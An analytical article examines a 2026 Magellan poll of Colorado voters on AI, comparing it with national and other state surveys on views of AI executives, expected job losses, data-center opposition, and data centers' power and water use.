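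(The two national polls are 25 points apart on Zuckerberg. The pollsters probably reached different sorts of people, or pressed them harder for an answer. It's a good reason not to make much of the 17 points between Colorado and the June poll.)

The ratings are also a poor guide to opinion of the companies, since many Americans evidently like Amazon but dislike its founder, Jeff Bezos. Climate Power found that 76% of its respondents had a favorable opinion of Amazon and 62% had a favorable opinion of Facebook.

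Politics is part of the reason. Zuckerberg and Altman both attended a White House dinner with Trump in September 2025, which can't have helped them in a state where most voters disapprove of the president. But courting Trump hasn't won over his supporters either. In the June 2025 poll, a majority of Trump voters thought executives' gestures toward him, such as donating to the inaugural fund and weakening fact-checking, were an act. In Colorado, even if every non-Republican voter disliked Zuckerberg, nearly 60% of Republicans would also have to dislike him for the total to reach 91%.

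When people explain their views in their own words, they often mix different kinds of reasons. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* quotes a 75-year-old Democrat in New Jersey who thought Elon Musk's intelligence was "outweighed by his avarice and hubris." She was judging his character, and might have said the same if he had no AI company. Another woman, in Louisiana, wanted Musk and his whole company jailed because of 23,000 images of children, which is a complaint about the company's conduct.

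Altman's 61% is probably the most useful of the three figures for judging attitudes to AI, because he is known mainly for his work on it. Zuckerberg had run Facebook for nearly two decades before ChatGPT appeared, so his figure may also reflect opinions of Facebook.

### Governments and schools

Majorities of Magellan's respondents don't trust local governments or school districts to use AI. This may be the most practical AI finding for the firm's clients, because a council can decide whether to use AI in its own services, such as a chatbot on its permits page.

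People might distrust a city's use of AI because they distrust the city or because they distrust AI. Pew's February survey found widespread distrust of both government and AI, though it asked about government regulating AI rather than using it. Two-thirds of adults (67%) had little or no confidence in the federal government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and about six in ten weren't confident that American companies would develop and use it responsibly. Two-thirds of Colorado voters dislike AI, so a council that wants to use it should at least expect questions about the technology itself.

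### Is Colorado more negative than the country?

National polls put the share of Americans who are negative about AI anywhere from about 40% to 75%. Most of that spread comes from the questions. Fortune (2026) reported an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in which 46% had a negative view of AI and 26% a positive one. That looks much milder than Colorado's 66%, but it leaves 28% who took neither side, compared with about 5% in Magellan's survey. One way around this is to count only people who did take a side:

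| Poll | Negative answer | Negative | Positive | Negative share of those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magellan, Aug.–Sept. 2026 | Unfavorable opinion of AI | 66% | 29% (estimate) | 69% |
| NBC News, Feb.–March 2026 | Negative view of AI | 46% | 26% | 64% |
| Pew, Feb. 2026 | Negative effect on society | 40% | 16% | 71% |
| Pew, June 2026 | More concerned than excited | 52% | 9% | 85% |
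| CNN, Sept. 2026 | Concerned about AI's growth | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| Climate Power, early 2026 | Pessimistic about AI's development | 41% | 44% | 48% |

The CNN figures, taken from KOA's *Three In Four Americans Concerned About AI Growth* (2026), add up to 100%, so respondents seem to have had just two choices. Pew's June questionnaire (Pew Research Center, 2026) also let people say they were "equally concerned and excited," and 37% did. Hardly anyone is mainly excited, which pushes the last column up to 85%. Concern is also different from dislike, since a person can be very concerned about a technology they admire.

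The NBC poll is the best match for Magellan's, because it also sampled registered voters and asked for a general opinion. Among people who took a side, the two are only five points apart, and the 20-point difference in the headline figures mostly disappears. (This assumes that people in the middle would split like everyone else if pushed. They might not.)

NBC's interviews were also six months older, and opinion of AI may have worsened in between. *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (630 KHOW, 2026) reports an October national poll in which 57% viewed AI negatively. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that the share expecting AI to harm the country was stable at 39% from spring to summer.

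If the October figure is accurate, Colorado is nine points more negative about AI than the nation. The state's politics would explain only a little of that gap. Even if Colorado had ten points more Democrats and ten points fewer Republicans than the country as a whole, which is a generous assumption, AI's favorable rating would be less than three points lower, based on Magellan's party figures. The other six points could reflect a real difference between Coloradans and other Americans, but they could just as easily come from a slightly different question or a slightly too critical sample.

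## Why do 77% expect AI to eliminate jobs?

Of the voters Magellan interviewed, 77% expect AI to eliminate jobs and 66% dislike AI. At least 11% therefore expect job losses without disliking AI, so general hostility to AI can't be the whole explanation.

It's less clear exactly what these voters expect, because neither Flaherty nor Wilson quotes the question or the possible answers. Flaherty summarizes the result as voters expecting AI to "eliminate jobs." Wilson writes that majorities foresee job loss for future generations, which may be the same question in other words. A voter might believe only that AI will remove some jobs, as most labor-saving inventions have, or might believe the much stronger claim that it will remove more jobs than it creates. Fear for one's own job is separate, since a retired person can hold both of those beliefs without it.

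If Magellan asked people to choose between "eliminate jobs," "create jobs" and "no effect," the 77% are mostly people who believe AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates. If people instead agreed or disagreed that AI will eliminate jobs, many may have meant only that it will eliminate some. Neither question would show how many Coloradans fear losing their own jobs.

Wilson gives no breakdown of the answers by group, but the 23% who answered some other way are too few for most large groups to have disagreed. Suppose women are half the sample and all of the 23% were women. Then 54% of women would still expect AI to eliminate jobs. The same goes for men, and for unaffiliated voters the minimum is 55%. (Republicans are only 22% of voters, so this arithmetic says nothing about them.)

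### Jobs in general and one's own job

Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats, asked voters about several of these worries side by side. Blue Rose Research (2026) reports these shares:

| Possible event | Concerned | Not concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Young people finding fewer openings because of AI | 79% | 17% |
| AI eliminating industries faster than new ones appear | 77% | 19% |
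| AI driving down wages for people like the respondent | 72% | 22% |
| Respondent or a relative losing a job to AI within a year | 56% | 38% |
| Respondent or a relative losing a job within a year | 52% | 42% |

Worry about the economy as a whole is more than 20 points higher than worry about one's own family. The Colorado figure is close to the figure for the economy, but the similarity doesn't mean much because the Colorado survey measured expectation and the other poll measured concern.

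In the last two rows, concern about losing a job was four points higher when the question mentioned AI. The two results can't both be taken literally, because anyone concerned about losing a job to AI should also be concerned about losing a job for any reason. Some respondents were evidently reacting to the words "artificial intelligence" as well as judging their own prospects.

Two polls from June 2026 differ in a similar way. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) reports that about 70% of 2,585 registered voters surveyed from June 1 to 4 were at least "somewhat concerned" that AI could replace their jobs. In Colorado Star's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption*, half feared that they or someone in their household could eventually lose a job to AI. The Reuters/Ipsos question ought to produce the higher number because it includes the rest of the household. The difference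 is probably due in good part to the phrase "somewhat concerned", which people with only mild worries can choose.

In February 2026, Emerson College Polling asked 1,000 likely voters in California how AI would affect the number of jobs in their own industry. Dallas Express reports that 63% expected a decrease, 29% no impact and 7.9% an increase. The poll covers only one state, but its question separates a net loss of jobs from turnover. Colorado's 77% looks fairly ordinary, since it's only a few points above what Pew found in June among both young and middle-aged adults nationally.

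The expectation of job losses is probably also less partisan than opinion of AI in general. Morning Consult's *Voter Attitudes on AI Headed into 2026* (2025) reports that 69% of 1,800 registered voters polled online agreed with the statement "I'm concerned that AI could negatively impact manufacturing jobs," including 70% of both Democrats and Republicans. In Colorado, by contrast, the parties are 28 points apart on whether they like AI.

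### What voters had been hearing

Employers had given voters reason to expect job losses. Through July 2026, companies named AI as a reason for 112,713 announced job cuts in the United States, compared with 54,836 in all of 2025, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). The count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoff announcements and helps laid-off workers find new jobs. News outlets cover a company that cuts 1,000 jobs and blames AI, but not a shop that hires a fourth employee because AI tools helped it grow. The shop's owner may not even connect the hire to AI.

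Respondents to the Magellan survey who disliked AI named job loss among their reasons. Many respondents had also used AI tools themselves, and someone who has watched ChatGPT write a passable report in a minute can easily imagine an employer using it for the same work.

The worst headlines about AI job cuts had passed by the time Magellan texted voters. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May, but for fewer than 9,000 in August, September and October combined. Without an earlier Colorado survey that asked the same question, there's no way to know whether the share expecting AI to eliminate jobs was higher than 77% in the spring.

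### Has AI eliminated jobs?

AI is already eliminating jobs, if we accept what employers say. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026), from a Chinese financial news site, reports that Challenger counted 142,393 job cuts attributed to AI from January through November 2026, and 214,218 since the firm began tracking them in 2023. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a similar count by the investment bank Goldman Sachs, which found 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026.

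These numbers are small relative to the workforce. Goldman equates 15 million people with about 9% of the workforce, which implies about 167 million workers. Challenger's total since 2023 equals about one worker in 800.

Both counts depend on the reasons companies choose to give. Blaming AI can make a firm with falling sales look modern, while a firm that fears bad publicity may not mention AI. Both counts also include planned cuts. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, so many of those jobs still exist. But Lichtenberg points out that Goldman's count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink because nobody replaces the people who leave.

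A few large announcements can also change the monthly figure greatly. Employers attributed 1,265 job cuts to AI in October and 20,992 in November. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, thought the more important change was in which employers were citing AI: "These are consumer products makers and insurers, not just technology companies" (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026).

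Meanwhile, announced job cuts have fallen overall. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counts 692,510 from January through November, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025. Much of that drop comes from government, where cuts fell by 92%, so the lower total isn't good evidence that private employers have stopped automating.

Colorado's losses are harder to determine. The state wasn't among the five with the most announced cuts in November, so its employers announced fewer than the 5,334 in fifth-place New York, including cuts made for any reason. Blumenfeld may be assigning cuts to the state where a company is based, since Ohio led the country in the month when Cincinnati-based Procter & Gamble announced its cuts. If so, Coloradans who lose jobs with out-of-state employers could be counted under another state.

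### Has AI eliminated more jobs than it has created?

Counting layoffs can't answer this, because nobody announces the other side of the ledger. One alternative is to ask employers directly. The Census Bureau runs a regular survey of businesses, and 25.0% of workplaces now use AI, Lichtenberg reports. Another 28.2% expect to within six months. Among computing and publishing firms the share is above 60%. (The Bureau widened its question in November 2025 from AI used to produce goods and services to AI used in any business function, so part of the growth since 2023 comes from the new wording.)

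Twice, the Bureau has also asked how AI affected a business's total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, gives both sets of answers:

| Effect on total employment | Dec. 2023–Feb. 2024 | Nov. 2025–Feb. 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Increased it | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased it | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

These percentages must be shares of the firms that use AI, because only about 5% of all firms used it in the first period, too few for 5.4% of all firms to have seen an effect. About a fifth of firms used AI in the second period, so roughly four in every thousand firms had cut jobs because of it, and slightly more had added them.

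Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, considers this unusually direct evidence that AI has had little effect on employment so far. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor market analytics firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that workers are not being replaced en masse: "we are not seeing that in the labor data."

I would trust the Census answers more than the layoff announcements, since a business has less to gain from impressing a government statistician.

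But the question records only how many firms changed their staffing, so a bank that cuts 5,000 people counts the same as a bakery that cuts one. It also misses losses at firms that don't use AI. If a restaurant designs its menus with a chatbot and stops paying a graphic designer, the designer's income falls but the restaurant's employment stays the same. The second round also ended in February, three months before announced AI layoffs reached a record.

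Goldman uses a model to capture some of what these surveys miss. As of June, its economists estimated that AI was reducing employment in the affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month, after allowing for gains. At that pace, the loss is about 132,000 jobs a year, less than 0.1% of the workforce. The estimate compares actual employment with a guess about what it would have been without AI, so it can include jobs that employers never advertised, but its accuracy depends on that guess. It also leaves out much of the hiring that AI causes elsewhere, notably in data center construction.

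There is some evidence that AI is already destroying more jobs than it creates in particular industries, but very little for the economy as a whole. AP's *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) describes a weak month, but unemployment fell to 4%, which would be hard to reconcile with mass replacement of workers.

### Young workers

National averages could hide damage to people looking for a first job. A company that wants fewer junior programmers can stop recruiting them without firing any, and that wouldn't show up in layoff counts.

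Goldman's figures show some signs of this. Unemployment among young tech workers has risen and is now above the rate for tech workers overall. In *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, Wilkins (2026) quotes the bank's August research, which found AI's drag on hiring "clearly visible" but "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers." The affected fields include marketing, graphic design and customer service. By late October, a Goldman memo also described effects in finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

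This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of AI. Tech companies may hire fewer beginners because they recruited too many a few years ago or because borrowing costs more. Goldman also found that industries with more AI use tend to have weaker job growth, but other causes could explain that too. A better test would compare junior and senior hiring within the same companies, before and after they adopted AI. The unemployment rate also misses underemployment, because a computer science graduate who settles for a job in a coffee shop counts as employed.

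Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that workers 35 and older are hurt most, with job searches running about five weeks longer. Both findings can be true, because young people may be hurt mainly by a lack of new openings, while older people mainly lose jobs they already have.

### Forecasts of larger losses

Economists who see small effects and those who expect large ones mostly agree about the figures so far but disagree about whether those figures are a guide to the future.

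Most businesses have barely changed how they work because of AI. Among firms that use generative AI, 85% named writing or editing documents and email as a main use, and only 13% named coding, according to Tabarrok. Of all the firms using AI, 64% had made no changes to accommodate it, and only 10% said it performed a task that an employee used to do. This could mean that AI is mainly a helpful tool, or that employers haven't yet tried the kind of AI that worries voters. A program that drafts emails saves an employee a few minutes, but one that can finish several days' work unsupervised could replace much of a job.

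The Census answers give the second reading some support. Among firms where AI had taken over employees' tasks, the share saying it took over "a large number" rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years. Firms giving that answer are still only about one in 700 overall.

In *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman, expects up to 9% of workers to lose their jobs during the transition to AI, with slower hiring reducing employment by another 3%. The forecast assumes that AI eventually raises productivity by 15%. In August 2025, Briggs and a colleague used the same assumption but estimated that 6% to 7% of workers would lose their jobs, within a range of 3% to 14%, so the estimate is sensitive to other choices in the model. If 15 million workers were displaced evenly over a decade, 1.5 million would lose their jobs each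 year, about ten times the pace of AI layoffs announced in 2026.

Briggs expects job losses from AI to be concentrated in recessions. In past decades, the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady during economic growth and fell during recessions. Across 25 occupations that earlier technologies disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for every percentage point that national unemployment rose. If AI follows this pattern, today's calm labor market is weak evidence of what will happen in the next downturn. However, the argument relies on data from older machines and software, which companies adopted more slowly than AI and used for narrower tasks.

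If Goldman's forecast comes true, voters who expect AI to eliminate jobs will be right, but the forecast doesn't establish whether their children will have fewer jobs to choose from. In June, Briggs said the same 15 million workers would be "reallocated to new positions." How many of them find new positions, and what those positions pay, depends on industries that may not exist yet.

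## How strong is opposition to data centers, and is Colorado unusual?

Three-quarters of the voters Magellan interviewed oppose data centers anywhere in Colorado. Opposition grows as the hypothetical site gets closer, reaching 82% for a voter's own city or town and 86% for the voter's neighborhood. (Magellan asked about a fourth distance too, but Wilson doesn't give the result.)

KOA reported that Magellan's analysts thought a fracking well 100 feet from a school would be easier to defend than a data center. At most 14% of voters favor a data center in their neighborhood, so the well would need support from only about one voter in seven to do better. It might have that much support in a state with a large oil and gas industry, but there is no matching question about the well, so the comparison is an experienced guess.

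### Not in my back yard

"Not in my back yard" opposition comes from people who accept a kind of project in general, such as a landfill, but object to having one near them. If Coloradans felt this way about data centers, few would oppose them in the state overall, but many would oppose one in their own neighborhood.

Opposition to a data center in the voter's own neighborhood (86%) is only 11 points higher than opposition to data centers anywhere in Colorado. If everyone who opposes them statewide also opposes one in their neighborhood, then 11% of voters would accept one elsewhere in the state but not nearby. That is about one in eight of the neighborhood opponents (11 ÷ 86). The other seven in eight don't want data centers anywhere in Colorado.

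A national poll that asked about this more directly found nearly the same proportion. In Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), 52% of respondents would not support data centers near areas where people live. Another 8% had no general objection but would not support one in their own community. This means that 13% of those opposed (8 out of 60) objected only to data centers in their own community. 16% of respondents supported building data centers near homes, including their own.

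Both surveys probably undercount people who would accept a data center somewhere. A voter worried about Colorado's rivers might accept data centers in Virginia, but Magellan would still count that voter as an opponent at every distance. Similarly, a respondent to Climate Power's question who objects to building near homes might not mind a data center in an empty desert. Respondents answering four similar questions in a row may also have repeated their first answer without much thought.

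Still, most opponents don't seem to be reacting to a nearby data center. In a national poll of voters by the public affairs firm Milltown Partners in May 2026, only 8% of those who opposed data centers knew of one near their home, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026).

Bove (2026), in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally*, makes a different claim, that these people are the only opponents who live near a data center. Bove also cites a Pew estimate that 38% of Americans live within five miles of a data center, while only 23% of people in the Milltown poll thought there might be one near their home. Evidently many people have a data center nearby without realizing it.

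Pew found that living close to a data center makes little difference to what people think of them. This fits the small gap in Colorado. If closeness itself were the main grievance, people who already have one nearby should be angrier than everyone else. (They may also have got used to it, or moved there because they didn't mind.)

### Disliking AI and opposing data centers

Miquel Vila, lead analyst at the monitoring project Data Center Watch, told Fortune that when people with no data center nearby oppose data centers, "what they oppose is AI." On this view, stopping a data center is the only way an ordinary person can slow AI down.

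This is probably true of some Coloradans, but it can't be true of all the opponents. In Magellan's survey, 82% of respondents oppose a data center in their city or town, but only 66% dislike AI. So at least 16% of voters oppose a local data center without disliking AI, which is nearly half of the 34% who don't dislike AI.

Oregon voters who dislike AI are much more likely to support a temporary halt to data center construction, though many who like AI support one too. DHM Research's *Oregonians Want Limits on Data Centers and AI* reports that 81% of voters with a negative opinion of AI supported a halt, compared with 40% of those with a positive opinion.

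The Annenberg Public Policy Center found an even weaker connection between opposition to data centers and people's use of AI. Among those who had used AI many times in the past month, 60% opposed new data centers in their area, compared with 64% of nonusers. Yet the heavy users were far less likely than nonusers to expect AI to harm the country (29% against 54%). In Colorado too, using ChatGPT probably does little to reduce opposition to data centers.

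Annenberg also has the best evidence that opinions of data centers and AI can change separately. Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points between its spring and summer surveys, while expectations of AI's effect on the country stayed about the same, so growing dislike of AI can't explain the increase.

### How much voters know

Wilson doesn't report how familiar Magellan's respondents were with data centers. The national figures suggest that a fair number of people have opinions about data centers but couldn't describe one.

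Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026) tested this in May by asking the 72% who said they knew what a data center is to describe one in a few words. Of those, 47% gave its core function and 28% gave its main application, so most of them had a reasonable idea. Only 1% of all voters mentioned the resources it consumes, but the question asked what a data center is, so this doesn't mean that voters were unaware of the power and water use.

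Nationally, 28% of voters don't know or aren't sure what a data center is. If the same is true in Colorado, where only 18% don't oppose a data center in their city or town, then at least 10% of voters oppose one without being sure what it is. Coloradans may well know more, after a summer of local arguments over moratoriums.

Question wording tends to sway people more when they know little about the subject. E&E News describes a Politico poll in which many respondents said they knew little about data centers, and their views changed noticeably when the question linked the facilities to Donald Trump. A majority supported building data centers in the United States, and many would have accepted one in their area even if it raised their electric bills slightly. Few polls from later in 2026 found such favorable results.

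### The rise in opposition since 2025

In March 2025, Change Research found that 65% of voters nationally supported building data centers. Support had fallen to 45% by December and to about 36% by April 2026.

Two other pollsters have also repeated their questions. The poll that Embold Research carried out for Heatmap Pro in August 2026 found a rise of 33 points in a year, NationofChange reports, and Common Dreams gives the earlier figure as 42%. The three series start from very different levels because they ask about different places, but they agree closely on speed:

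| Poll | Where | Period | Opposed | Rise per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research | Across the U.S. | March 2025–April 2026 | 14% to 53% | 3.0 points |
| Embold | Near respondent's home | Year to August 2026 | 42% to 75% | 2.8 points |
| Annenberg | Respondent's area | Feb.–March to June–July 2026 | 49% to 61% | 3.0 points |

Opposition to data centers has risen by three points a month, which is unusually fast, since opposition to many policies changes by only a few points a year. Parks (2026), in *Data center popularity low across the political spectrum*, reports that opposition to data centers near voters' homes rose across the political spectrum between January and July.

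One poll doesn't fit this history. Clark and Halsey (2026), at the California Institute of Technology, surveyed 2,000 registered voters through YouGov in December 2025 and found that over 60% opposed AI data centers in their area, well above the 49% Annenberg found two or three months later. Perhaps people opposed local projects before they turned against data centers in general, and Annenberg's neutral answer option hid some of that local opposition.

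No earlier Colorado survey included Magellan's question, so the trend in the state is unknown. If opinion there changed as fast as in the Embold poll, about half of Colorado voters in the summer of 2025 would have opposed a data center in their city or town, so a council that approved one then might not have been going against its voters.

### Other polls on local data centers

The table compares Magellan's result with those of five other 2026 polls that asked about data centers near the respondent. The CNBC figures come from Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), and the Texas figures come from the Texas Politics Project (2026), a polling program at the University of Texas.

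| Poll | Respondents | Where | Oppose | Support | Neither or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magellan, Aug.–Sept. | 1,389 Colorado voters | City or town | 82% | n/a | n/a |
| Embold, Aug. | 2,045 U.S. voters | Near where they live | 75% | n/a | n/a |
| CNBC, Oct. | U.S. voters | Within 10 miles | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Annenberg, June–July | 1,320 U.S. adult citizens | In their area | 61% | 14% | 25% |
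| Texas, Aug. | 1,200 Texas voters | In their community | 57% | 30% | 14% |
| Milltown, May | 6,872 U.S. voters | Near their home | 34% | 38% | 28% |

Colorado's figure is the highest, 48 points above the Milltown poll's. Opinion can't really differ that much between Colorado and the country, so most of this gap must come from how and when the pollsters asked.

**Neutral answers.** Annenberg offered the option of neither supporting nor opposing new data centers, and a quarter of respondents chose it. The Texas poll offered only "don't know/no opinion", which 14% chose. People with a mild preference may be willing to pick "neither" but not to say they have no opinion.

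Among people who took a side, 81% were opposed in the Annenberg survey (61 ÷ 75) and 83% in the CNBC poll. Magellan's figure is 82% if everyone had to choose a side, and could be higher otherwise. By this measure, Colorado looks close to average.

The extra opponents in polls like Magellan's, which offer no neutral answer, don't seem to be people with mild views. In the Embold poll, 61% were *strongly* opposed, compared with 44% in Annenberg's and 41% in Texas. The share who were only somewhat opposed was nearly the same in all three, between 14% and 16%. People who would rather have said "neither" are unlikely to call themselves strongly opposed, so the missing neutral option can't be the main reason for Embold's higher number.

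The more likely reason is that Embold, which recruited by text as Magellan did, reached angrier people. Timing could also explain some of the difference, since Embold's interviews came about five weeks after the midpoint of Annenberg's. At three points a month, that would account for about four of the 17 points.

People may picture quite different distances when asked about data centers "near your home", "in your area" or "in your city or town". A ten-mile radius around a house in Broomfield includes several other cities, while a neighborhood may be a few streets.

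Magellan's own results show how little this matters. Changing "city or town" to "neighborhood" raised opposition by four points, and widening the question to the whole state lowered it by seven. No choice among the local wordings could produce a gap of 20 points in Colorado. (It could matter more in a state where fewer people oppose data centers in general.)

Magellan, Embold and the Texas pollsters interviewed registered voters, while Annenberg interviewed adult citizens, registered or not. People who haven't registered probably follow local politics less closely, so more of them would choose a neutral answer. They are also younger on average, and Annenberg found more opposition among people under 30 (70%) than among those 65 and over (57%). These two effects would move measured opposition in opposite directions, and neither looks large enough to change a poll's overall result by more than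 a few points.

**Timing.** The polls in the table span five months. At the pace of early 2026, opposition would have risen by about 15 points over that period, but the rise may have slowed over the summer. The Texas pollsters asked the same question in June and August and found 56% opposed, then 57%. CNBC's 63% in October is also close to Annenberg's 61% in early July, although the wordings differ. Magellan's interviews came two months after Annenberg's, so timing could explain zero to six points of their 21-point gap.

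### The Milltown poll

Milltown Partners is the only pollster in the table to find more supporters than opponents, and the explanations so far don't fully account for the difference. In a Gallup poll published the same month, over 70% of Americans opposed a data center near them, Bove reports. Counting all of Milltown's neutral and unsure respondents as opponents would raise opposition in its poll to only 62%.

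Milltown recruited people from online panels and interviewed extra voters in Texas, Georgia, Michigan, California and North Carolina, which have data center projects under way. The extra Texans can't have raised Milltown's national support figure, since only 29% of Texas voters supported a local data center in June, nine points below that figure. Online recruitment can't fully explain the figure either, since YouGov also interviewed Texans online and most of them were opposed.

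The remaining possible explanations for the 38% are the exact question and the particular panels. Milltown advises leading AI labs, whose interests might have influenced the wording. But the same poll found that three times as many people supported a moratorium as opposed one, a result that a firm trying to please those clients is unlikely to have wanted. It seems best to treat the 38% as an outlier and give it little weight when judging Colorado.

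### Colorado and other states

The other Western polls mostly asked different questions, so their results can't go in the table, but they still help in judging Magellan's statewide figure of 75%.

Montana's result is the closest match to Colorado's. In a September poll for the news site Montana Free Press, nearly 75% of Montana voters opposed new AI data centers, with broad opposition across party lines (MATR, *Nearly 75% of Montana voters oppose new AI data centers*, 2026). Montana reliably votes Republican in presidential elections, while Colorado votes Democratic. If voters in two such different states give the same answer, Colorado's result owes little to its politics.

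In Oregon, DHM Research found that 71% of voters had a negative impression of data centers. This question is milder than Magellan's, since people can dislike something without wanting to stop it, but the surveys are otherwise similar. Like Magellan, DHM is a local firm that paid for its own poll, and it reached its 600 voters in July by phone and by text messages linking to an online questionnaire (VanderHart, 2026, *Oregonians are extremely skeptical of data centers, new polling suggests*). Oregon already has about 125 data centers, roughly twice as many as Colorado, so having more of them evidently hasn't made people like them.

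Opposition in Utah looks lower, at 53%, but the question was about one real project. KSL's *New poll shows Utahns have soured on Box Elder data center* identifies it as the Stratos Project, which the investor Kevin O'Leary proposes to build in Box Elder County, in northwestern Utah. Most Utahns live elsewhere, and some presumably had no opinion of the project. A named project also comes with a developer and promises about jobs and water, which can win over some people and put off others. Voters asked about a hypothetical data center have to imagine these details, and in 2026 they seem to expect bad ones.

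A poll in Larimer County, Colorado, found 94% of respondents opposed to new data centers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Coloradans Should Require Data Center Measurements They Can Trust*. A share that high is rare in a representative survey on a disputed subject, so people who already cared about the issue may have been more likely to take part. For that reason, the poll shouldn't count as confirmation of Magellan's result.

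Texas gives the sharpest contrast with Colorado, at 57% opposed locally against 82%. Party is an obvious suspect, because Texas Republicans are evenly divided (45% support a data center in their community and 43% oppose one) while 75% of Democrats are opposed. The October survey by Sokhey and colleagues allows a rough test. It puts Colorado's adults at 47% Democrats, 18% independents and 35% Republicans, counting people who lean toward a party as members of it. If each group in Colorado answered as its counterpart did in Texas, total opposition would be:

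(0.47 × 75) + (0.18 × 54) + (0.35 × 43) = 60%

So Colorado's mix of parties would raise the Texas figure by only three points, leaving 22 to explain. (The calculation assumes that both surveys sort people into parties in the same way.)

Part of that remainder is probably a real difference between the states. Texans were more positive than negative about how building more data centers would affect seven of the 13 areas pollsters asked about. Only 16% of Magellan's respondents agreed that the benefits to the local economy outweigh the potential impact. The questions aren't equivalent, but two states with the same opinion would be unlikely to produce both results.

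Texas also has more data centers planned than any other state. A Texas Tribune count found 248, mostly in rural Republican counties (Insurance Journal, *New Poll Shows Majority of Texans Oppose Data Center Construction*, 2026). Opposition is slightly higher among rural Texans (60%) than in the state as a whole, so the industry's plans don't explain why Texans are friendlier to data centers than Coloradans.

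Water could matter more. In a Colorado College poll of Western states (2026), 80% of voters called data centers a threat to water quality and supply. That concern may explain why Montana, Oregon and Colorado have similar figures, though Clark and Halsey found little difference between regions in late 2025.

### How much of the 82% depends on method?

The Embold poll is the best national comparison because it shares Magellan's likely weaknesses. Both firms invited registered voters by text in August, so if texting attracts angry people, it should have inflated opposition in both polls. Colorado's 82% is seven points above Embold's 75%, and a gap that large would rarely occur by chance between samples of this size.

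Magellan's section on AI may account for some of Colorado's seven-point gap with the country, if voters answered it first. Mentioning AI added four points to opposition in Change Research's test, and subtracting those leaves a gap of three. Colorado's politics would explain another point or two, based on Annenberg's finding that 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans are opposed. Opposition to data centers is probably three to seven points higher in Colorado than in the country as a whole.

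The level of opposition is harder to estimate than whether Colorado is unusual. If the whole 14-point gap between the Embold and Annenberg polls is an effect of texting, subtracting it from Magellan's 82% leaves 68% opposed in Colorado. If instead Magellan's voters all had to take a side, and a quarter of both supporters and opponents would have chosen "neither" if they could, opposition would be 62% (82 × 0.75).

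Subtracting for both would leave 51%, but would almost certainly count some of the same effect twice, because Annenberg's neutral option helped create the 14-point gap. Method could plausibly account for 14 to 20 of the 82 points. If so, a survey of all Colorado adults that offered a neutral answer would find opposition in the 60s.

The survey by Sokhey and colleagues also asked Colorado adults about data centers, so it can be used to check Magellan's 82%. Opposition of 60–69% in that survey wouldn't contradict Magellan's result, but opposition well below half would suggest that Magellan's sample was far from representative.

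The number of supporters may matter more to a city council than the exact number of opponents, and the best national polls agree much more closely on support. Support for a nearby data center was 13% in the CNBC poll and 14% in Annenberg's, and the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* puts it close to 20%. In Colorado, support for a data center in the voter's own city or town is at most 18%, unless Magellan's sample is wrong. If the survey had offered a neutral option, some opponents would have chosen it, but support wouldn't have increased.

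## Are voters right about power, water and electricity bills?

Most voters in Magellan's survey agreed that data centers use too much power (83%) and too much water (82%). Only 16% agreed that the benefits to the local economy outweigh the potential impact. Wilson gives figures for only these three of the eight statements, but also mentions "widespread agreement" that data centers will drive up electricity costs for nearby neighborhoods.

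People tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster shows them, which may have raised the first two figures a little, but the effect can't have been large because so few agreed with the favorable statement. These complaints aren't limited to Colorado. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, reports that the share of Americans who think data centers are bad for energy costs and the environment has risen since January.

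"Too much" is partly a value judgment. The Boulder man who finds generative AI useless would presumably object to any amount of water. The Arapahoe County woman who mentioned the drought said "We better be 1,000% sure we have a plan" for the extra power and water, a demand that is easier to check.

### Power

Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Data Centers in Colorado* puts data centers' share of the state's electricity at 3.1% in 2025. The alliance, an advocacy group that opposes restrictions on data centers, cites the figure as proof that they don't use a significant amount. But 3.1% is quite a lot for 68 sites in a state of six million people. That count of operating data centers comes from the Federation of American Scientists, which wants Colorado to make them report their resource use.

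The present share is also a poor guide to what new data centers would use. The federation counts another 17 that developers have proposed or started, including five of at least 100 megawatts. Together those five could draw 1,977 megawatts. An average Colorado household uses 8.302 megawatt-hours a year, so the comparison with homes is:

1,977 × 8,760 hours = 17.3 million megawatt-hours a year

17.3 million ÷ 8.302 = 2.1 million households, or 84% of all households in the state

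The federation estimates that the five projects would use electricity equal to about a third of the renewable energy Colorado generates in 2030. If the state meets its goal of getting 80% of its electricity from renewables by then, the projects would use about 27% of all Colorado's electricity.

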